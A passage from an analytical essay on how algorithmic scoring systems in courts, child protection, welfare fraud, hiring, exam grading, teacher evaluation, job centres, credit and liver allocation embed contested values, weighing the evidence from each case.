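The theorems do not determine which kind of fairness a court should choose. People who side with Northpointe want a court to treat equally risky defendants alike. A judge who set a higher cut-off for group A would release some people who are more dangerous than people she detains from group B, and the victims of those she releases might well live in group A's neighbourhoods. People who side with ProPublica care about how mistakes are distributed among those who would have done no harm. In the example, such a person is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

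Some philosophers deny that both sides are describing fairness. Brian Hedden (2021) imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias and are randomly assigned to two rooms. A forecaster who gives every coin its exact chance of landing heads is unfair to nobody. But if one room happens to have more coins that favour heads, its false-alarm rate will be higher. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal false-alarm rates, though his example does not rule out calibration as a requirement. So a gap between 47 and 12 per cent does not prove unfairness by itself. The analogy is weaker for a real court, which does not know anyone's exact chance of offending. Defendants' racial groups and neighbourhoods also affect their lives, unlike the randomly assigned rooms.

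In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian look for the source of such disagreements. They distinguish between the traits a decision-maker cares about, the data that record those traits, and the decision. Under the worldview they call "what you see is what you get", the data roughly preserve the real differences between people, so a fair system treats people with similar records similarly and may flag a larger share of one group. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not really differ in the trait and any gap in the data comes from how society has treated or measured them, so a fair system flags the same share of each group. A method that guarantees fairness under one worldview can produce unfairness under the other. Since nobody can observe the traits directly, nobody can tell from the data which worldview to adopt.

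ProPublica and Northpointe both counted errors by comparing predictions with recorded offences. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in group A and only 40 per cent of those in group B. The records will then show reoffending rates of 50 and 20 per cent, as in the example. Many of group B's "false alarms" will be people who did reoffend, and neither side's percentages will accurately measure how well the scores predict reoffending.

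The dispute is good evidence for the weak claim, because two defensible standards of fairness fit the same purpose and statistics alone can't settle which to use. It also supports the middle claim. If the court in the example could flag only 490 people in total, equalising the false-alarm rates would mean flagging fewer people in group A and more in group B. The dispute is poor evidence for the strong claim. Friedler and colleagues use "We're all equal" to mean an assumption about how traits are distributed, and someone who rejects it can still believe that everyone has the same moral worth. Courts keep arrest records but rarely record lost jobs, so leaving out the harm of detention doesn't necessarily imply that defendants matter less than victims.

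### Removing a child from home

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, and the county Department of Human Services' page on the tool describes it as still in use. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, such as those of truancy or a parent's drug use, the staff who answer the telephone use the tool to help them decide whether to investigate. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the children in the developers' data, ranked by their estimated probability of removal from home within two years.

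Los Angeles County, Illinois and Oregon have all shut down their risk-scoring tools for child protection, Oregon's in June 2022, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023). But Los Angeles later introduced another, from largely the same developers as Allegheny's.

Allegheny's original version also predicted whether someone would report a child again after staff had decided not to investigate. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains why the developers dropped this target in late 2018. A high score could reflect a custody dispute in which people kept phoning about the same issue. Black children were more over-represented in reports than at any later stage. Staff also felt that many high-scoring calls did not need investigation.

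These are sensible reasons, but the change had a drawback. New reports come from the community rather than the agency, and they bear on what happens to a child if nobody investigates, which Zhang and Coston treat as the right target for this decision. The remaining model learns from children whose families the county investigated, so it estimates how likely removal is after an investigation. It would therefore tend to give a low score to a child in serious danger if investigators would probably leave that child at home.

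In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the department argues that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency, because a judge decides and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. Court review helps protect families against unjustified removals, but it does less to make the removal data independent of the agency, since judges see only the families that the agency brings to court. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge valid concerns that the tool predicts how the system will respond to a family rather than the underlying danger.

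To test this, they matched children's scores with hospital records. An odds ratio of 1 in the table means high-risk children were no more likely than others to have a hospital visit of that kind after the report.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
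| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The scores seem to reflect some real danger, though less reliably for Black children. The developers used cancer as a placebo test, because a tool that detects only abuse should not predict it, and concluded that the tool passed. But for children who were not Black, the association with cancer was statistically significant and about as strong as the one with abusive injury. Cancer is rare, so the estimate is imprecise, but high scores may partly reflect which families use the hospital most. Another difficulty, according to *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), is that an agency is likely to intervene in high-risk families and so change what happens to them.

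The department's page leaves out these complications. It describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years", without explaining that "harm" here means removal, which can itself be among the worst things that happen to a child. Investigations do harm too. Families describe them as frightening, invasive and stigmatising, according to *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool’s Overestimation of Utility and Risk* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023).

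### Values in the design of the Allegheny tool

The developers made other choices besides the target. For the American Civil Liberties Union's *The Devil is in the Details*, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) obtained the county's data on reports from 2010 to 2014 and the weights of a version in use in 2021. They identified three values in the tool's design.

The tool scores each child separately, but staff see only the highest score in the household, or a label that depends on it. Gerchick and colleagues call this "risky by association". They imagine a family whose children are 5, 10 and 15 years old and score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the whole family counts as high risk because of the oldest child's score. Under this rule, 33 per cent of Black households in the data would have been labelled high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. Black households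 also scored higher on average than others with the same number of children, so family size alone does not explain the gap.

A second value is that more data are better. The developers used records from jails, juvenile probation and public mental health services. A family that pays for private treatment leaves no record of it in the public mental health data. In some pairs of people with otherwise identical data, a record of behavioural health care for the alleged perpetrator raised the score by up to three points. But when Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model without the juvenile probation data, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737.

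They call the third value "marked in perpetuity", because some variables record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on probation, and nothing a parent does later can change that record. The jail variable applied to 65 per cent of Black households and 40 per cent of others. Here too, dropping all the "ever" variables lowered the AUC by only 0.002.

The retraining results are strong evidence for the weak claim, because if two models predict equally well, accuracy cannot be the reason for choosing the one that uses a parent's old jail record. The results are weaker evidence for the middle claim. Among reports that named at least five children, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others. Removing the "ever" variables reduced this gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 points. Taking the highest score in each household seems to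 affect the gap more, but it also increases the total number of high-risk families. A fair comparison would raise the cut-off until that total was the same.

The county did not comment on these findings before publication, but it had already made its main argument in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019). There it agreed with the ethicists it had consulted that failing to use the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise significant ethical issues. Before the tool, staff had to search through many records quickly, and they screened out one in four of the children the model placed in the highest-risk group. Children whom the agency overlooks because nobody has time to read their files have a strong claim to better prediction.

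However, accuracy depends on which errors one counts. Moon and colleagues built a model from standard risk questionnaires to predict which children would return to their parents. It was right 86.4 per cent of the time, but it identified only 16.7 per cent of the children who did not return.

The county also has evidence in the tool's favour. Its summary of a Stanford study, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), compares about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. In the later period, staff investigated fewer low-scoring children and many more high-scoring ones, and removals fell. In *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the department cites other research in which the racial gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 per cent. A randomised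 trial of a similar tool in Colorado also found smaller racial gaps. The Stanford comparison spans the pandemic and changes in policy, so the tool may not explain all of the differences it found.

These results do not contradict those of Gerchick and colleagues, who examined how the tool scores families. The county compares its staff's decisions before and after the tool arrived, and a score with a racial gap can still narrow the gap in decisions if the gap was wider when staff worked without it. But the county treats a removal as a sign that a child was in danger when it trains the model, and treats fewer removals as a success when it evaluates the tool. These uses are consistent if removals fell because fewer children were in danger. If judges or caseworkers instead became more reluctant to separate families, fewer removals would not show that children were safer.

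Child protection supports the strong claim better than the courts do, because people disagree deeply about what makes a good family. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a large body of research finding that child protection risk tools focus on families' problems and ignore their strengths. A grandmother who lives nearby or a mother who has stopped drinking may matter more to a child's life than an old probation record.

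In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) examined an older risk questionnaire from Washington State. They found that a parent's poor cooperation with the agency had the largest odds ratio of any significant item in a model of overall risk. This seems to reflect an ideal of parenthood in which good parents do as officials ask, though a simpler explanation is that help cannot protect a child whose parents refuse it. Caseworkers filled in the questionnaire themselves, so any such ideal was theirs before it was part of a model.

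### Suspected benefit fraud

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam scored people on welfare for their risk of fraud and investigated those with the highest scores. The city stopped after an outside review raised concerns. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model, its code and its training data, which covered people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. According to the website *rotterdam risk score*, scores appeared to depend on gender and on skill in Dutch, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

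The journalists called the system "a machine which finds vulnerability suspicious". This may be a fair description of its effects, and it supports the middle claim, but it does not show that anyone in Rotterdam thought people with poor Dutch were dishonest. People with poor Dutch may make more mistakes on official forms, or earlier investigators may have looked harder at them. A model trained on past investigations would reproduce either pattern.

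Amsterdam tried to do better with a model called Smart Check. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city wanted to stop people from running up debts when they receive money they must later repay, spare honest applicants an unpleasant investigation and keep welfare affordable. The model used 15 data points, including information on housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. When tests of an early version showed bias, the city revised it. By the city's own analysis, the new version treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost every sensitive characteristic, such as age and nationality.

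The city then tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023. Smart Check labelled each application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement officer checked the positive labels, a colleague investigated the applications whose labels seemed justified, and a third official decided on the benefit. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, describing an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough, and abandoned it. The register gives September 2023 as the end date.

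Amsterdam's failure suggests that testing on old cases is not enough, because new applicants can differ from earlier ones. The Dutch researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026) that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. She suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

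Even a model that treated men and women identically would have served only some of the city's aims. A city could use much the same data to search for residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, or who receive too little. If it searches only for overpayments, it counts money wrongly paid as a harm, but not money wrongly withheld. This supports the weak and middle claims. A finance department that wants to balance its budget would also search only for overpayments, so this choice does not establish the strong claim, whose defenders would say that the city regards poor people as suspects.

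### Does predicting an outcome endorse it?

Predicting an outcome does not imply approving of it. An analyst can predict that a child will be removed from home without approving of the removal, and a judge can read a COMPAS score and still think that the police arrest too many people. This objection succeeds if the question is whether a model by itself implies approval of what it predicts.

But agencies also act on their predictions. Suppose one child has a 30 per cent chance of removal and a 2 per cent chance of serious injury, and another has a 10 per cent chance of removal and a 6 per cent chance of serious injury. An agency that can investigate only one family and chooses by predicted removal will visit the first child. This is enough to support the middle claim, because the child at greater risk of injury goes without a visit even if nobody at the agency believes that removal matters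 more than injury.

An agency's predictions can affect its own later data. As Gerchick and colleagues point out, the Allegheny tool influences which families the county investigates, and investigations lead to the removals that the tool predicts. The developers avoided the simplest form of this feedback loop by training the tool only on investigated families, so that a group does not look riskier just because the county investigates more of its families. But the tool also uses earlier reports and contacts with the agency as evidence, so a family that the county investigates because of a high score has a longer file the next time someone reports it.

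Defenders reply that a score only informs a human decision. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, finds some support for this in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. Allegheny County's policy, however, is to investigate the highest-scoring reports by default, and a supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. The policy covered 24 per cent of reports in 2019.

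The action that follows a prediction can matter as much as the prediction itself. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from predicting maltreatment towards preventive systems in which errors do less damage. Allegheny County's preventive programme, Hello Baby, uses a predictive model to decide which parents of newborns should get the most intensive offer of help. Parents can refuse, so a false alarm costs the county some money and brings the family an offer it did not need. By contrast, a false alarm from the county's screening tool may lead to an investigator visiting the family.

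## What do hiring, credit, school and job-centre scores count as merit?

Employers, examiners, job centres and lenders score people for promise. A high score can lead to an interview, a university place, a training course or a loan, and we often say that people who get these things have earned them. These scores therefore have more to do with merit than estimates of who will be arrested do.

### What makes an employee good

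Barocas and Selbst (2014) point out in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that a firm that wants software to find good employees must first define "good" by something it can measure, such as high sales, fast production or long tenure. Each definition can favour different people. For example, a shop with one sales job and three applicants might choose a different person if it ranked them by predicted tenure instead of predicted sales.

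| Applicant | Months before leaving | Monthly profit on sales | Manager's rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 36 | £3,000 | 3.6 |
| Grace | 14 | £6,000 | 3.2 |
| Hugo | 22 | £4,500 | 4.5 |

A shop that selects for tenure hires Farid, one that selects for sales hires Grace, and one that selects for ratings hires Hugo. An owner who cares only about money can calculate which of them to hire. Suppose it costs £20,000 to fill the job each time someone leaves. Spread over Grace's 14 months, that is about £1,430 a month, so she is worth about £4,570 a month to the shop, compared with £3,590 for Hugo and £2,440 for Farid. For this owner, tenure was the wrong target. But an owner who thinks that a good employee also helps newcomers has to decide how much that help is worth, which can't be calculated from the sales records.

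Testing hiring criteria against a measured target, such as sales, can correct an employer's prejudices about merit. Reinsch and Goltz describe a large financial services company that traditionally hired people with good grades from the best schools. A statistical analysis found that neither predicted sales. Other targets introduce new prejudices. According to *Data-Driven Discrimination*, one company found that the distance between home and work strongly predicted how long employees stayed. An employer who used that finding would favour applicants with short commutes, which few people would call merit. In a city where Black and white families live in different districts, that employer would partly be selecting by race.

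A manager's rating is an opinion, and so is a past decision to admit or hire someone. Barocas and Selbst discuss St George's, a London medical school that in the 1980s screened applicants with a program designed to copy its earlier admissions decisions. The program marked down women and people with non-European names, as the staff had done. An applicant had to resemble the people the school used to choose in order to score well.

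### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known lawsuit over hiring software, the plaintiffs similarly allege that the software company Workday's AI learns what a desirable applicant looks like from employers' existing staff. Workday denies this. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed the suit in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's tools and was rejected every time.

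*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes Candidate Skills Match, one of Workday's tools. The tool compares the skills named in a job advertisement with those in an application and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday told the court that the tool does not "assess or predict applicants' likelihood of success in a role". If that is right, its standard for a good employee comes almost entirely from the employer's advertisement, and it misses whatever the advertisement and the application leave out.

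Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but she allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 she provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim as a group. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

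By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). That month Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent larger ones. It argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It adds that applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has found that the tools put anyone at a disadvantage, so the case does not yet support even the middle claim.

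The politics of the case involve a dispute about merit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, backed Mobley early on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump told the agency to stop relying on disparate impact. Pinto Brown PLLC's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case* gives the title of his order as "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". Critics of disparate impact think judging employers by group results pushes them away from hiring on merit. Its defenders think those results can reveal that employers are rejecting qualified people for reasons unrelated to the job. Both sides want employers to hire on merit, much as the rival supporters in Gallie's imaginary sport all want the best team to win.

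### Grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, instructed the exams regulator, Ofqual, that the distribution of grades should as far as possible resemble that of earlier years. For each subject, schools sent in the grade that they thought each pupil would have achieved, and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, Ofqual's algorithm then worked roughly as follows:

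1. It took the share of the school's pupils who had achieved each grade in the subject over the previous three years, C.
2. From pupils' results at 16 and national data, it predicted the share of the 2020 class that would achieve each grade, q, and did the same for the school's earlier classes, p.
3. It set the share for 2020 at C + q − p, with a smaller correction if some pupils' earlier results were missing.
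4. It handed out the grades in the order of the school's ranking.
5. It adjusted the grade boundaries so that national results stayed close to those of earlier years.

Suppose 5 per cent of a school's past chemistry pupils got an A*, the top grade. The prediction from national data is 8 per cent for those past pupils and 13 per cent for the present class. The present class's share of A*s is then 5 + 13 − 8 = 10 per cent, or two pupils in a class of 20. If the teacher thinks four pupils have earned an A*, two of them will get a lower grade, however good their work was.

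In the results Ofqual published on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered 39.1 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed and raised 2.2 per cent. It left the teachers' grades alone where a school had five or fewer candidates in a subject, because past results are a poor predictor for so small a group. This helped private schools, which have smaller classes. The share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points on the year before, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. After four days of protests, the government let pupils keep their teachers' grades if these were higher. Teachers set the grades again in 2021, and exams returned in 2022.

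Ofqual had good reasons for not simply accepting the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 to about 38 per cent, and a university comparing applicants from 2019 and 2020 needs an A to mean much the same in both years. Some schools were also more generous than others, so pupils with strict teachers would have lost out. But an exam gives a brilliant pupil at a weak school a chance to do better than anyone there has done before. The algorithm largely removed that chance, because it based her grade partly on the results of earlier pupils at her school.

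This is some of the best evidence for the strong claim from any of these systems. A written instruction shows that the government put a stable distribution first, and officials rejected a workable alternative because it would not have kept the distribution stable. People reasonably disagree about whether merit is the quality of a pupil's own work or her place in a ranking that means the same every year. But this is a dispute about merit, and nothing in the instruction implies that pupils at weaker schools matter less as people.

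### The value a teacher adds

American school districts have used pupils' scores to rate their teachers. One widely used system is EVAAS (Education Value-Added Assessment System), from the software company SAS. Jacobs and Wallach give the equations of its main model. For a pupil who has one teacher each year, her score in the second year is

y₂ = μ₂ + τ₁ + τ₂ + ε

where μ₂ is the average score in the district or state, τ₁ and τ₂ are the effects of her first and second teachers, and ε is an error that averages zero. The model assumes that test scores capture everything that matters about a teacher, that teachers' effects simply add up and do not fade, and that nothing else systematically moves a pupil away from the average. If the head always gives the most disruptive children to the same experienced teacher, the model will blame her for their scores.

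EVAAS treats each teacher as average until there is enough evidence to the contrary. A simplified version shows how much evidence that takes. Let s be the standard deviation of teachers' true effects, and e that of pupils' scores for all other reasons. If a class of n pupils scores d points above expectation, the best estimate of the teacher's effect is

d × ns²/(ns² + e²)

With s = 3, e = 15 and 25 pupils, the fraction is 225/(225 + 225), or one half, so a teacher whose class scores 4 points above expectation gets 2 points. After three such classes the fraction is three quarters, and she gets 3 points. On these figures, the correlation between teachers' results in one year and the next would be only 0.5, even if no teacher got better or worse.

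Real teacher scores are about that unstable. In 2009 Daniel McCaffrey and colleagues, using similar models, found year-to-year correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary school teachers in Florida and 0.3 to 0.7 for those in middle schools. The New York teacher whose score rose from 6 to 96 was an extreme case, but large swings are to be expected. Jacobs and Wallach also mention Sarah Wysocki, who received a low score from another value-added model despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.

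Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff reported in 2014 that pupils of teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. But teachers also do good that test scores don't measure. In a 2018 study of teachers in North Carolina, Kirabo Jackson measured their effects on test scores and on behaviour, as measured by absences, suspensions and course grades. Many teachers who improved test scores did not improve behaviour, and vice versa, and the effects on behaviour better predicted whether pupils finished high school. A district that changed its target from test scores to behaviour would therefore reward different teachers, which supports the middle claim.

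Houston used EVAAS scores in decisions about dismissing teachers in the early 2010s. SAS kept its program secret, so teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not promptly correct a mistake because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's score. The teachers' union sued. In May 2017 a federal judge let the case go to trial because the district may have denied teachers a fair procedure, but rejected the argument that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all. The judge never had to decide whether raising test scores is what makes a good teacher. In the settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not verify. It had already let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016, though states including Tennessee and North Carolina kept using EVAAS.

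### Three groups of jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a system in 2018 that would sort unemployed people into three groups by their chance of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes the groups. People in group A had more than a 66 per cent chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months. People in group C had less than a 25 per cent chance of at least six months' work in the next two years. Everyone else was in group B. The AMS planned to give group B the most support because it thought expensive programmes did little for the others.

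The published example of the model deducted 0.14 for being a woman and 0.15 for having care duties, which it counted only for women. The head of the AMS said this was because, in the data, such duties hardly affected men's prospects. The deductions apply to the logarithm of the odds. For a man with a 68 per cent chance of work, that is ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. An otherwise identical woman gets 0.61, which is a 65 per cent chance, and one with care duties gets 0.46, or 61 per cent. The man falls into group A and both women into group B, where they would get more help than he does. Near the lower threshold, however, a similar deduction could mean less help for the woman. If a man had a 26 per cent chance, she would have 23 per cent and fall into group C.

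Critics accused the AMS of discriminating against women. The AMS replied that the model showed the "harsh reality" of the labour market. An office can predict women's disadvantage without approving of it, and could use the forecast to give mothers extra help. Allhutter and colleagues answer that the designers still chose which data and attributes would represent that reality, and that the model treats unemployment as a matter of jobseekers' own characteristics and leaves out wider causes.

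The use of the scores is more open to criticism than the coefficients. People in group C would have kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures but lost expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. If such training does not help them find work, paying for it is wasteful by the AMS's standard. But that standard counts only days in employment, so a course that improved someone's health or confidence without leading to a job would count as a failure. Raising a child or nursing a parent does not count either, and affects the score only by lowering the predicted amount of paid work.

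The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Higher Administrative Court, notes that the model ignored motivation, as well as addiction, debt and housing. The groups therefore don't seem to rank people by how much they deserve help, since a system for rewarding effort would hardly leave effort out. A sick 58-year-old would probably score low however hard she looked for work. Allhutter and colleagues give some support for seeing the groups as such a ranking, since they place the system within a wider policy that treats people on benefits as morally obliged to work. The court's ruling also cites the law that governs the AMS, which requires both economy and suitable support for people at particular risk of unemployment. The three groups favour economy, which supports the middle claim, but there is less evidence for the strong claim here than for England's grades.

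The litigation took five years and concerned a different question, whether the system complied with data protection law. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, saying it lacked a proper legal basis and might in practice make decisions automatically. A court annulled the ban that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in 2023. In September 2025 the lower court again found for the AMS, because advisers made the final decision and could override the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). By then the AMS had deleted the system, which had cost about €2.5 million. The head of the AMS said the system would not be revived, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

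### From repayment to reputation

A lender can object that none of this applies to credit. The most common American credit score, FICO, ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. A person can score badly because she has been ill or has never borrowed, and a lender can turn her down and still think highly of her. Barocas and Selbst add that lenders defined creditworthiness rather than discovered it, largely as the ability to keep up minimum monthly payments. Someone who stays in debt for decades but always pays on time can therefore score very well. This makes it harder to read the score as a judgment about how people ought to live.

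The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy reply that lenders' scores are also used outside lending. In articles from 2013 and 2017 and in their book *The Ordinal Society* (2024), they argue that people's positions in scoring systems increasingly determine what they can buy and at what price. Advantages in one market carry over to others and accumulate into what they call "übercapital". Since scores seem to reflect people's own behaviour, the results also look deserved. On this view, a score becomes a measure of standing because many people consult it, whatever its makers meant it to predict.

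The wide use of credit scores does not prove that people treat them as measures of character, because the scores may predict several things. Car insurers in most American states use credit records, and in 2007 the Federal Trade Commission found that these help to predict claims. Employers are a better test. Many check applicants' credit reports, yet in 2010 an official of TransUnion, one of the main credit bureaus, told Oregon legislators that the company had no research linking the reports to job performance or fraud. An employer who rejects someone over her debts without such evidence cannot easily claim to be only making a prediction. Barbara Kiviat interviewed hiring staff for a study published in 2019 and found that they looked for moral explanations of applicants' debts and were readier to excuse medical bills than overspending. This supports the strong claim, because the staff treated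 a financial record as a sign of character. But they were reading detailed reports rather than scores, and they made the moral judgement themselves.

European law has begun to cover the companies that produce scores, not only the lenders that use them. In December 2023, the European Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in what others do. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled on a complaint against both a credit bureau and an energy supplier about automated decisions. The European Union's ban on some forms of social scoring reflects a similar concern about scores being used in unrelated parts of people's lives.

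### Should merit decide?

Even a perfect measure of merit would not settle how much should depend on merit. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that people do not deserve their talents, or the luck of living in a society that rewards them. He also thinks when everyone believes a competition is fair, winners become arrogant and losers feel humiliated because they can no longer blame the rules. If he is right, removing every bias from a hiring score could make rejection more painful.

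In *The Aristocracy of Talent* (2021), Adrian Wooldridge defends meritocracy by comparing it with the system it replaced, in which people inherited posts, bought them or got them through friends. He blames today's failings largely on rich parents who buy advantages for their children, so he wants to extend selection by merit. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan goes beyond this practical case and argues that justice consists in giving people what they deserve on their merits.

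Friedrich Hayek argued in 1960 that markets reward people for the value of what they provide to others, which has little to do with moral merit, and that a free society should not pretend otherwise. A lender who agrees can defend ranking borrowers without believing that any of them deserves a loan. Sandel doubts that people can separate value from merit for long when so much depends on the ranking, and Kiviat's interviews suggest that some employers do not separate them.

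Sandel proposes that the most selective universities choose by lottery among all applicants who can do the work. A score would then set a minimum standard but no longer rank those above it. The obvious drawback is that a lottery ignores real differences between qualified applicants, which matters more when the score measures those differences well. With a measure as noisy as one year of a teacher's results, drawing lots between two people with similar scores would be little worse than picking the higher scorer.

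## What counts as benefit when an algorithm allocates donor organs and other scarce help?

A donor liver usually goes to one person, and some of the people still waiting will die before another suitable one arrives. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the UK's active waiting list, according to a notice from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service (*Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*). People who design such lists usually talk about need and benefit rather than merit, and they have to decide what these words mean.

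### Need, utility and benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Until then it offered livers to regional transplant centres, where doctors chose among their own patients by estimated need. Now, when a donor has died of a brain injury, as about half have, a computer compares the liver with the adults on the national list and selects the patient to be offered it first. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, doctors at a nearby centre still choose the recipient. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed are on separate, faster lists.

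The designers considered three goals. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, set out the arguments when it invited patients to comment on the scheme.

| Goal | Who goes first | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The sickest | Fewer people die waiting; doctors can predict fairly well who is close to death | The sickest may not live as long afterwards |
| Utility | Those who will live longest after a transplant | Each liver provides the most years of life | The sickest wait longer and more of them die; survival after a transplant is hard to predict |
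| Benefit | Those whose lives a transplant will extend most | Balances the other two | Some of the sickest still miss out; success is the hardest to measure |

The NHS chose benefit. Its Transplant Benefit Score estimates how long a patient would live with this particular liver and how long without a transplant, and subtracts one from the other, counting only the next five years. Let S₁(t) be the chance that she is alive t days from now if she gets the liver, and S₀(t) the chance if she gets none. Five years is 1,826 days, so

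score = ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

The integral adds up the difference between her chance of being alive with the liver and her chance without it, for every day of the period. Yearly steps give a rough approximation. If her chances in the five years are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85 with the liver, she can expect 4.5 years of life within the period. If they are 0.60, 0.30, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04 without it, she can expect 1.17 years. Her benefit is 3.33 years, or about 1,216 days.

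*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes a simulation that partly informed the choice of benefit as the basis for offering livers. The statisticians built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would have received livers in a separate set of past cases if the NHS had used the first model, the second, or the difference between them. Using the difference gave the best results, judged by the number of deaths on the list and the years that patients lived. This is good evidence for anyone who already accepts those two measures. The simulation could not show that they were the right ones, and neither includes how patients feel while they wait.

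### Five years or a lifetime

Attia and colleagues (2024) examined how age affects the score. They combined synthetic data with the Scottish transplant unit's records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease who were ill enough to join the list, then calculated the score's predictions. The median predictions, in days, were as follows.

| | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
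| Predicted survival without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference between these two medians | 1,336 | 712 |
| Median Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ because one is the difference between two medians and the other is the median of the patients' individual differences. Suppose three patients would live 1,600, 1,500 and 1,700 days with a transplant and 200, 900 and 300 days without one. The medians are 1,600 and 300 days, which differ by 1,300. The patients' individual gains are 1,400, 600 and 1,400 days, and their median is 1,400.

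If one patient from each age group had predictions matching the medians, ranking by need would put the older patient first, because she would be expected to live 263 days without a transplant and the younger one 861. Benefit would also favour the older patient, by 624 days. Even utility would favour her, by 26 days, although one would expect a younger person to live longer with a new liver. This is because the score counts only five years of survival, and both patients are likely to survive most of that period after a transplant, so their scores can differ little. Of the 624-day difference in benefit, 598 days come from predicted survival without a transplant.

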